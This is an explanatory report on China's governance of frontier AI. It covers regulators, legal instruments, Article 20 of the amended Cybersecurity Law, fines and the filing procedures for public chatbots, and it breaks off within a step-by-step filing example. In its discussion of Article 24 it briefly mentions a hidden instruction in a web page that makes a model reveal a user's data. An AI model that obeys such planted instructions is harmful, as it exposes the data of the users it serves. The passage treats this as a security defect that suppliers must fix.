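# How China controls frontier AI: the Cybersecurity Law, computing power and rules for models in products

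## China's AI regulators, legal instruments and frontier developers

China has no single statute on artificial intelligence. A company that trains a large model there, opens it to the public, builds it into a phone or ships it abroad deals with a different authority at almost every step, and each authority applies its own body of law. The most central statute is the Cybersecurity Law (CSL), China's basic law on network security, which dates from 2017 and gained its first article on AI through an amendment in force since 1 January 2026. Separate rules cover public chatbots and products that contain a model, and the state also plans chips and data centres and controls exports. These measures most affect frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The government wants Chinese companies to build them and also wants to keep them under control.

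### Who regulates what

No Chinese agency regulates only AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a system in which the central government sets the direction and existing regulators apply it within their own remits. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, matters most to developers. It led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and runs the filing and security assessment procedures. Under a second name, the CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so its instructions carry both Party and state authority. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against AI services that had skipped filing, failed to label generated content or let false information spread. In June it opened a platform for the public to report violations.

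The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, especially in telecoms and manufacturing, and also helps to regulate it. It co-issued the trial measures on AI ethics review that took effect in March 2026. Under those measures, an ethics committee inside the organisation reviews most AI projects, while some high-risk work, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings, may also need review by outside experts.

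The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, is responsible for infrastructure, and its officials now usually give the updates on a future AI law. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, the area that the October 2026 proposal to restrict transfers of model weights falls under. The Ministry of Public Security handles fraud, deepfakes and other crimes committed with AI. Its cases can be small and political, such as one reported in People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, in which police detained a man in Taizhou for using AI to fabricate a story that two officials had been disciplined.

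The technical detail comes largely from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity and data security standards but cannot impose fines. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is not binding, though Legal 500 credits it with influencing later measures and standards. Health, finance and market regulators add rules for their own sectors.

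### The legal instruments, from statute to spoken instruction

Chinese authorities use at least seven kinds of instrument on AI companies. The table runs from the greatest formal force to the least.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Binding; can create any administrative penalty | Cybersecurity Law, whose Article 20 concerns AI |
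| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding; ranks below statutes | Network Data Security Management Regulations (in force 2025), with a duty to secure generative AI training data |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, alone or with others | Binding; only light penalties on its own authority | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Binding on the technical points it covers | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content |
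| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Not binding in itself | GB/T 45654-2025 on the basic security of generative AI services |
| Policy opinion | Government or Party bodies | Steers officials; creates no direct duty for companies | Draft opinions on data rules for AI (November 2026) |
| Window guidance | Officials, orally or in meetings | No formal force | Reported instruction of 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia chip |

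Most of the rules that an AI company deals with day to day are departmental rules, shown in the third row. These are quick to write, but without a statute behind them they can impose only warnings, public criticism and modest fines. The CAC's rules for generative AI therefore rely on statutes. According to Legal 500, the 2023 measures apply the duties in the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws to AI services. This is one reason the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI matters even though it contains few detailed obligations.

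A legal instrument's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical influence. Recommended standards are not legally binding, but regulators and companies widely use them to judge whether a service meets the law, and a developer that ignores one has to show compliance some other way. China issued 27 national AI standards in 2025.

Gao (2026), in *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展*, reports that the National Data Administration opened a draft policy opinion for comment on 26 November. Its twelve measures include applying data property rights to AI, encouraging companies to pay for data and setting up risk controls for what AI companies' systems produce. The measures don't bind developers yet, but they indicate where the next binding rules may come.

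Window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions to companies, is the hardest regulatory tool to assess. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Such instructions leave no public text for companies to challenge or outsiders to check, so outsiders depend on leaks to learn about them.

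### Why there is still no AI law

The government once planned a single AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI Law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee, according to a timeline attached to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), which the outlet labels as AI-generated. The 2025 plan replaced the draft with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. In October 2025, the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, which Caixin Global interprets as a shift from the stalled comprehensive law to rules for particular sectors.

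Chinese lawyers call the alternative "small-incision" legislation, meaning a short rule for one technology or one use, written when a problem appears. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives the fullest defence of it in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argues that separate rules fit better because AI in a hospital and AI in a video app raise different problems, and a law wide enough for both risks stating only general principles. Court cases and local experiments meanwhile supply the experience that a later national law would need. He would hold off on that law until legislators understand how the technology develops, how industry uses it and how the present rules perform. People's Daily quotes Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, as saying that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life is unrealistic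 and could stifle it.

This argument is reasonable, but it makes the history look more orderly than it was. A government that had always meant to proceed step by step probably wouldn't have listed a draft AI Law two years in a row. Zhi himself acknowledges that under this approach, the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment lack authority because they are set in departmental rules. He wants them moved into higher law. He also thinks that rules are scarcest on training data, ownership and the sharing of proceeds, and that this gap holds the industry back most.

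Local legislatures are filling some of the gaps in national rules. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents local AI legislation as exploratory work for later national safety rules. But local regulations apply only within the province or city that passes them, which makes them less useful for governing a model available nationwide.

Official language on AI legislation became firmer during 2026. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reported that in March the NPC Standing Committee promised only further research. The preface to the State Council's plan of 11 May included a call to accelerate a comprehensive law. However, the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists fourteen draft laws due for submission to the Standing Committee, on subjects from water to customs, and none on AI. The Standing Committee's plan, published the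 same day, kept AI among the projects for research and drafting, to be deliberated if circumstances allowed.

On 31 July an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law", according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that China still had no national AI statute. The Standing Committee closed its session three days later. The AI item in the headline of Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

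No official draft of an AI law was public by the start of December 2026. The drafts in circulation are academic. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Another comes from scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, and Caixin lists a third, from Zhejiang University, that appeared in October. Even if a law is enacted, the narrower rules would probably remain in force. Wang paired the comprehensive law with further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses of AI.

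### The developers

Most of this report concerns six companies. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, became known worldwide with its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. These three companies have largely released their main models with open weights, which anyone can download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest only through its own cloud. Tencent makes the Hunyuan models and owns WeChat, which matters more to regulators because an AI feature in the messaging app can reach most of the country. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and offers its leading models mainly as a service.

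By mid-2026 the leading Chinese systems trailed the strongest closed American models by about three to eight months, according to assessments that Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, cite from a US government testing centre and a Washington think tank. They also observe that frontier work in China had spread beyond DeepSeek to Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The estimate covers the leading group and gives no separate figure for Tencent or ByteDance, and its range shows how much such numbers depend on the choice of test. Even eight months is short by the standards of lawmaking. If the gap holds, by the time a rule that takes a year to write is finished, Chinese models will be more capable than the best American ones were when drafting began.

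### Weights, parameters and training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and copy it. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up control over who can do this, because it cannot recall the copies. It can instead offer access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software then sends a request to the developer's servers and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. This lets the developer watch for misuse, cut a customer off or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order it to do so.

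Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and a routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their size can be given as total parameters or as active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. The amount of calculation per token depends on the active parameters. ITHome reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have released models at the trillion-parameter scale, but it is hard to estimate their training cost from that figure alone.

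The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For each training token, every active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. Hence the common approximation:

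training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Prabhakar and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which implies about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That rate is believable for the H800, which supports the estimate. Mistakenly using the model's total parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much, and could put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

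The approximation also leaves out failed runs, smaller trial models and the extra computation needed to handle long texts, and it doesn't account well for the reinforcement learning that developers now add after the main training run. It depends on a token count that only the developer knows for certain, so an authority that wants to apply a compute threshold needs access to the company's or the data centre's records.

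A state can take hold of a model at five points:

- Chips: it can influence which processors companies buy, and where data centres go up and get power.
- Training: it can regulate the data and require ethics review, though the 2023 generative AI measures exempt research that stays closed to the public.
- Release: it can demand a filing before a service opens to the public, as the CAC does.
- Embedding: it can place duties on the company that builds a model into an app or device, whether through an API or by installing a copy.
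- Export: it can require registration or a licence before technology or weights go abroad, which works only while the weights are not already free to download.

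## What the amended Cybersecurity Law does

The Cybersecurity Law affects AI companies mainly through provisions that don't mention AI. Its duties fall on "network operators". CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A company that runs a chatbot, sells access to a model through an API or puts one into an online app therefore has the same basic security duties as an online shop. The 2025 amendment barely changed those duties. It raised the fines for neglecting them, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI that imposes no duties on companies.

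### How a bill about fines gained an AI article

The amendment began as a revision of penalties. The CAC opened a first draft for comment in September 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) quotes the draft's stated purpose as "modifying and improving the legal responsibilities" for different breaches. By then, a company could be fined far more for the same careless handling of a database under the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, than under the Cybersecurity Law.

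NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a page on a site tracking the Chinese legislature, lists a second consultation from 28 March to 27 April 2025, a first reading at the NPC Standing Committee's session of 8–12 September, and adoption on 28 October after a second reading. The September text contained nothing on AI, according to the AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's report. If that is right, the AI article was added to the bill and adopted in less than seven weeks.

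*After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the official explanation of how the draft was reviewed. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the draft article by article on 28 September, with CAC officials present, and met again on 15 October. Its report of 24 October attributes the AI article to requests from some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public. It also proposed a new Article 3, which puts cybersecurity work under Communist Party leadership, and a cross-reference to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law.

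The wording on AI changed again in the last four days before adoption. The committee had proposed that the state "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The adopted text still calls for stronger supervision, but it no longer mentions innovation in supervision and it adds a promise to promote the application of AI. The edit is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it doesn't suggest that legislators were in a hurry to restrain the industry.

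China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025) reported that Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the bill five days before its adoption as a way to balance AI development and security. In China Policy's *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, he also describes the revision as piecemeal and centred on legal liability. The second description fits the text better, because most of the amendment's fourteen items deal with penalties and one deals with AI.

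### Article 20, clause by clause

Article 20 is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, next to provisions on public education and the training of cybersecurity staff. Its clauses set out what the state supports, advances, improves, strengthens or promotes. The table lists them in order, along with, where one exists, a rule elsewhere that does bind companies on the same subject.

| Clause of Article 20 | Effect on a company | Binding rule elsewhere |
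|---|---|---|
| Support for basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms | States policy; creates no right to funding | None needed |
| Building of training data resources and computing power | States policy; gives no company a claim to data or chips | Duty to secure generative AI training data, in the 2025 network data regulations |
| Better ethical norms for AI | States policy | Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026 |
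| Stronger risk monitoring and assessment | Does not specify who must assess what, or when | Yearly security tests for critical information infrastructure (Article 40); yearly risk assessments for holders of important data |
| Stronger security supervision | Directs regulators; gives them no new power | Duty to cooperate with lawful inspections (Article 51) |
| Promotion of AI applications and healthy development | States policy | None needed |
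| Use of AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity | States policy; nobody has to adopt such tools | General security duties (Article 23) |

The last clause adapts a paragraph of the old Article 18, which expressed state support for new network technologies in security management. The amendment deleted that paragraph and put a similar one, with AI added, into Article 20.

Article 20 has no direct force against companies. Each fine in the chapter on legal liability applies to breaches of specific articles, and Article 20 is not among them. A regulator that thinks a developer has assessed its model's risks badly must use another provision to impose a penalty.

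Chinese scholars who study the subject mostly describe the article as encouraging AI development. In Huanqiu's *新修订的网络安全法今起施行* (2026), Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, stressed its support for that development. Her colleague Zhao Peng put more weight on protecting rights. He told Jin Xin, in *促进人工智能健康发展* (2026), that the state must support innovation and also bring the technology into society smoothly, to protect the legal rights it affects.

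### The duties behind the fines

The provisions that do bind AI companies are older and more concrete. Article 23 requires network operators to name a person responsible for cybersecurity, take technical measures against intrusion, keep network logs for at least six months, classify their data, and back up and encrypt important data. An official five-level ranking, based on the harm a successful attack would do, determines how much protection a network needs. Article 27 also requires operators to have an emergency plan, act on incidents and report them.

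Article 24 applies to anyone who supplies a network product or service. A supplier that discovers a security defect must fix it at once, tell users and report it to the authorities, and it may not end security maintenance early. For a developer whose model runs inside hundreds of other companies' apps, this may matter more than Article 20. An ordinary software flaw in the API clearly counts as a security defect. It is less certain that a weakness specific to AI counts, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that makes a model reveal a user's data, but the wording ("security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks") is broad enough to include it.

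Articles 42 to 44 cover personal information. An operator must have consent to collect it, may not collect what the service doesn't need, and must inform users and regulators if it leaks.

The content rules fit AI less well. Article 49 dates from 2016 and was written with forums and social media in mind. It requires operators to remove prohibited information that their users publish, but a chatbot's answer is not something a user has published. Article 52 closes part of the gap by letting regulators who discover prohibited information order an operator to stop transmitting it, whatever its origin. Article 69 penalises operators that refuse. The CAC has to rely on its separate rules for generative AI for any duties that begin before such an order.

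### Penalties under the old and the amended law

The table gives the main fines in renminbi (RMB). The new amounts come from CSET's translation of the amended statute. The old ones come from the former article on ordinary operators, as quoted in the Beijing police's guide to penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. "Individual" means the manager or employee directly responsible.

| Breach | Company, old law | Company, amended law | Individual, old law | Individual, amended law |
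|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties, ordinary operator: first finding | Warning only | Warning; fine of 10,000–50,000 possible | None | None |
| Same: refusal to correct, or harm | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 5,000–50,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Security duties, critical infrastructure: first finding | Warning only | Warning; fine of 50,000–100,000 possible | None | None |
| Same: refusal to correct, or harm | 100,000–1 million | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
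| Security duties: severe consequences | No separate tier | 500,000–2 million | No separate tier | 50,000–200,000 |
| Security duties: exceptionally severe consequences | No separate tier | 2–10 million | No separate tier | 200,000–1 million |
| Prohibited content: first finding | Warning; loss of illegal gains | Warning and public criticism; fine of 50,000–500,000 possible | None | None |
| Same: refusal to correct, or serious case | 100,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
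| Prohibited content: exceptionally severe | No separate tier | 2–10 million | No separate tier | 200,000–1 million |

Two changes matter most in practice. Regulators can now fine a company without first showing that it ignored a warning or caused harm. The maximum fine for an ordinary operator's security failures has also risen from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million where the consequences are severe, with a further tier above that. Individual managers can be fined up to RMB 1 million, which would hurt many of them more than the corporate fine would hurt their employer.

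Regulators can order a company to stop business only for some violations, and summaries of the law are often unclear about which. Article 61, which punishes failures of network security, provides only for correction orders, warnings and fines. Regulators can suspend a service, close a website or app, or revoke a licence when a company breaks the rules on prohibited content, real-name registration, security testing or the certification of key equipment. The amendment added apps to what they can close. In the most serious content cases, which carry a fine of RMB 2–10 million, regulators must also impose a suspension, closure or revocation, because the Constitution and Law Committee had the word "may" deleted from the draft.

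A large developer would lose far more from the closure of an app with tens of millions of users than from a fine. The top fine for a security failure or for prohibited content is RMB 10 million, about $1.4 million. DeepSeek, a much smaller company than Alibaba or Tencent, put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The top fine would have been a quarter of that.

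The amendment also allows leniency. Article 73 refers regulators to the general Law on Administrative Penalties, which lets them reduce or waive a penalty. A company that breaks a rule for the first time, does little harm and corrects the fault promptly may escape punishment altogether. This partly offsets the amendment's removal of the compulsory first warning. Regulators now have more discretion both to punish and to be lenient, and companies that cooperate stand to gain more from it than those that argue.

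### Who can face the RMB 10 million fine

Published summaries differ on whether the top fine for security failures applies to every operator or only to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks such as power, finance and telecoms whose failure would seriously harm the country. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives a maximum of RMB 10 million for critical infrastructure operators and RMB 2 million for all others. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), which the NPC carries on its own site, also describes the top tier as one for critical infrastructure. A law-firm summary on Mondaq includes ordinary network security failures in the top tier.

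The statute supports the wider reading, in which the RMB 10 million tier covers ordinary operators as well as critical infrastructure. Article 61 deals with ordinary operators in its first paragraph and critical infrastructure in its second. The third paragraph, which contains both higher tiers, begins with "the acts described in the preceding two paragraphs" and does not appear to limit the RMB 10 million tier to either group. Article 62 also supports this reading because it applies the same third paragraph to suppliers of defective products, who need not operate any infrastructure themselves.

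The narrower reading probably comes from the text's only example of "exceptionally severe consequences", which is the loss of critical infrastructure's primary functions. But the words "such as" precede the example, so other consequences can qualify. An ordinary operator or supplier could also cause that loss, for instance if a developer's compromised update brought down a power company's control system. The Library of Congress's figures are a fair forecast of what most companies risk, but the legal limit is higher.

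### A worked example: a data leak from an app with a built-in model

Suppose a tutoring app sends its pupils' questions to an outside developer's model through an API. The app company stores the chat histories, with names and phone numbers, in an unencrypted database and ignores a known flaw in the server. Hackers copy the records of several million users.

The app company has broken Article 23, since it neither encrypted important data nor took proper measures against intrusion. If it had no emergency plan or did not report the incident, it has also broken Article 27. The leak alone is not an offence under these articles, so a company that had met every requirement and still lost the data would have a defence.

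The statute lists "large-scale data leakage" as an example of severe consequences, so the third paragraph of Article 61 applies. The company faces a fine of RMB 500,000 to 2 million, and the manager responsible faces one of RMB 50,000 to 200,000. Under the old law, the maximum fines would have been RMB 100,000 and RMB 50,000 respectively. The statute doesn't give a threshold for "large-scale", but a leak affecting several million users would very likely count. The range would be the same if the app belonged to critical infrastructure, because the higher tiers apply equally to critical infrastructure operators and other operators.

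The total liability could be higher because the records contain personal information, and Article 71 of the Cybersecurity Law refers violations of personal information rules to other statutes. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can bring a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Chinese law forbids two fines for the same act and applies the heavier one, so in a serious case the Cybersecurity Law's new ceiling might not apply. Users can also sue for damages.

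The model's developer pays nothing in this case because the data leaked from someone else's server. If the intruders took the questions from the developer's own logs, the developer is fined as the network operator that failed to protect them. It also faces a fine under Article 62, in the same RMB 500,000 to 2 million tier, if the intruders got in through a flaw in its software that it knew about and did not repair or report. An app company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines cannot share the blame with the developer in this way, at least for data that never leaves its servers.

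### Foreign companies and individuals

The old law covered foreigners who attacked critical information infrastructure in China and caused serious consequences. Article 77 now imposes legal liability for any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, even without serious consequences. If the consequences are serious, the Ministry of Public Security and other central departments may also freeze the assets of the organisation or person concerned, or take "other necessary sanctions", which the law doesn't list.

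How far Article 77 reaches depends on the law's definition of cybersecurity, which includes the secrecy and integrity of data as well as the running of networks. Greenberg Traurig concludes that the article may cover sensitive data collected in China even after a company has moved it abroad. By the same logic, it would apply to a foreign group that broke into a Chinese laboratory's servers and copied unpublished model weights, since the weights are data stored on a network. The old text would have covered the theft only if the laboratory counted as critical infrastructure.

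A foreign developer that only lets people in China use its chatbot is less exposed. The law still generally covers networks within China, and for prohibited content from abroad, Article 52 gives regulators the simpler option of having the service blocked. Asset freezes also work only on assets that China can reach, so they threaten a multinational with a Chinese subsidiary far more than a hacking group without one. As of February 2026, Greenberg Traurig knew of no announced investigation or penalty against a company outside China.

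### What regulators have done with the law in 2026

Lawyers have read Article 20 in two ways. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* says it reflects existing AI policies, which would make it largely symbolic. Zhang Yanlai, the director of a law firm in Zhejiang, sees it as a legal foundation for future AI safety rules, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's report.

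Zhang's reading has a sound basis in Chinese law. A ministry may impose duties on companies only if they have a basis in a statute or a State Council instrument. A sentence in a statute about stronger risk assessment and supervision for AI gives the CAC something to cite when it writes such a duty. But the CAC issued its 2023 measures on generative AI without that sentence. And a rule based on Article 20 alone would carry no serious penalty, because the statute attaches none to that article.

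The most relevant new rule of 2026 gives Zhang little support so far. On 18 June the CAC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment, in force since 20 August. They apply most strictly to companies that process important data, a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. National Law Review (2026) sets out the procedure:

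- A company that processes important data must assess its risks at least once a year and submit the report within 20 working days of completing it. It must keep the report for three years.
- It must assess again when a major change could harm the security of the data. Official commentary gives the start of AI model training as one example of such a change.
- It may do the work itself or hire an outside institution, but it may not use the same institution for more than three years running.
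- After a large leak, or where processing seriously threatens national security or the public interest, provincial or higher authorities can order an assessment by a certified institution. The company must open its systems, data, logs and premises to the assessors, and it has 15 working days to report on its repairs.
- Companies with only general data are encouraged to assess themselves every three years.

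The tutoring company in the example could therefore face an ordered assessment as well as a fine, even if it held no important data. A model developer's yearly duty depends on whether its training data includes important data, and much text scraped from the public web probably doesn't qualify. The assessments under the measures cover data security, so a developer with a well-guarded data centre could pass even if its model gives dangerous answers.

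The duty to assess network data security risks also has its legal origin outside Article 20 and would exist without it. In Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026), a CAC official said the risk assessment measures implement the Data Security Law, the network data regulations and other legislation. Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026) adds the Cybersecurity Law to the list. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* traces the measures to a single sentence in the 2025 network data regulations. Fines for breaking them come from the Data Security Law, which has its own RMB 500,000 to 2 million tier for large leaks and, unlike Article 61, allows regulators to suspend the business.

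Other planned rules follow the same pattern. Cooley's *中国年末发布多项网络与数据安全重要法规征求意见稿* (2025) discusses three drafts from the last weeks of 2025, which the law firm sees as a sign of determination to enforce the cybersecurity and data laws more strictly. One became the June measures. Another concerns police inspections of cyberspace, and the third covers personal information on platforms with more than 50 million registered or 10 million monthly users, which includes the most popular chatbots. None of the three is specifically about AI. On this evidence, Article 20 is better read as symbolic for now. That would change if the CAC issued a measure citing the article for a duty with no other basis in statute.

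Arnold & Porter's *Chinese Regulators Publish New Model Cases on Network Data Security Protection* (2026) covers eight penalty cases under the cybersecurity and data laws, which the CAC's Shanghai office released on 16 January. The companies included a logistics technology firm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Shanghai Cyberspace Administration published typical data protection enforcement cases including cybersecurity enforcement*. The amendment had taken effect only fifteen days earlier, so the cases almost certainly concern conduct under the old text.

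When AI does appear in a case, it is often incidental. Jin Xin describes a Beijing company whose app uploaded lists of the other apps that users installed and removed, even when the app was not in use. It also demanded unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI avatars. The same conduct would have been a violation in an app without AI.

Cases mainly about AI have tended to rest on narrower rules than the Cybersecurity Law. In February 2026 the CAC published the results of investigations into platforms that had spread AI-generated content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. In the same month the market regulator publicised a fine of RMB 62,692.70 against a Shanghai company for deceptive marketing of AI services, an amount close to the bottom of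 the Cybersecurity Law's scale. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62'692.7 fine* lists the case under unfair competition. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes that in June the police were publicising cases against people who had used AI to spread rumours or fake a police interview.

None of these cases is a Cybersecurity Law fine against a developer of frontier models. That is weak evidence of leniency, because Chinese regulators choose which cases to publicise and can settle many privately, as their practice before the amendment suggests they do. In 2025 local CAC offices summoned the representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about eleven summonses for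 every operator fined. Since January 2026 officials holding such talks have been able to impose a fine immediately.

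## Security assessment and filing before public release

Most fines under the Cybersecurity Law come after something has gone wrong, but a public chatbot in China must also pass a check before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require this check. The CAC and six other central bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of what its model generates, which fills a gap in the Cybersecurity Law's older rules on posts by users. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. A company that builds another provider's model into its own app goes through a lighter local procedure, application registration, provided the model has already been filed.

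### Which services need a filing

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a frontier model, test it on its own servers and give it to all its staff without filing anything.

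As written, Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the measures don't define. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese and British registers and found that China in practice applies the article to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users.

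The word "public" has no definition either, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers services sold only to businesses. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes two views. On one view, a provider isn't serving the public if it has a few named corporate customers who use the model only internally. On the other, a company is serving the public if it sells a standard product to any business that asks, or if its customers pass the output on to their own users. The firm warns against relying on a business-to-business label alone.

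The filing rule covers services, so it fits open-weight models poorly. A laboratory that only posts weights for download arguably provides no service that generates content, but anyone who runs those weights for the public clearly does. *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a law-firm guide on Mondaq, says a company that hosts an unfiled open-source model on its own servers must follow the full filing route. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai need filings anyway because they also run public chatbots, so the gap would matter more for a laboratory that only published weights.

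Foreign services fall under the measures if people in China can use them, and Article 20 lets the CAC have them blocked if they break the rules. In every case that Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes, the applicant was a Chinese legal entity. Siemens, for example, completed a filing for its own model, Xiaoyu, in December 2025.

### Algorithm filing and model filing

Chinese companies use the word *beian* (备案, filing) for two procedures. The older one, algorithm filing, began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which apply to news feeds, short-video apps and search rankings, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. Rules on synthetic media extended algorithm filing in January 2023 to tools such as AI dubbing and virtual idols.

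Model filing has a weaker basis in the text. Article 17 requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, but it doesn't mention a separate filing for the model. The CAC developed that procedure in practice, and its notices cite the Interim Measures as a whole. Pi and colleagues call the result a *de facto* dual system, and they found no explicit legal basis for the mix of paperwork, meetings and testing that a model goes through.

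| | Algorithm filing | Model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules behind it | 2022 recommendation rules; 2023 synthetic media rules | 2023 Interim Measures, without an article on the procedure |
| What regulators examine | How a function of the service affects its users | The model's training data, safety measures and test results |
| Where the company applies | Central CAC | Provincial CAC office; the central CAC completes the filing |
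| Form of the review | Standard forms, entirely online | Online documents, meetings and repeated testing |
| Entries in late 2025 | 5,822 (November) | 748 (end of December) |

A public chatbot normally needs both, which *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing". As a result, generative AI services offered to end users made up 67.3 per cent of the algorithm register entries that Pi and colleagues counted, which came from 3,787 organisations. Tencent had 33 entries, ByteDance 23 and DeepSeek two. The CAC published DeepSeek's first entry in June 2024, seven months before the company's chatbot became famous. The number of entries depends on how many products a company runs, so it is a poor measure of how advanced its models are.

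### One model's way through the gate

Suppose a Beijing laboratory wants to open a new chatbot to the public.

1. **Testing at home.** The laboratory assesses its training data and its model's answers against the national standard described below. It writes most of the test questions itself.
2. **Papers.** It submits its business licence, proof of identity for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment and its website licence. It also describes the product, each route by which users reach the model, the number of monthly users and the protections for minors. For the model filing it adds the user agreement, the rules its data annotators follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
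3. **Provincial review.** The Beijing office of the CAC examines the documents, questions the company and tests the model. This can take several rounds, since the office may ask for changes and then test again.
4. **Central decision.** The filing is complete only at the CAC's national level, which issues a filing number.
5. **Publication.** The CAC adds the service to a list that it now updates about every two months. The laboratory must display the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.

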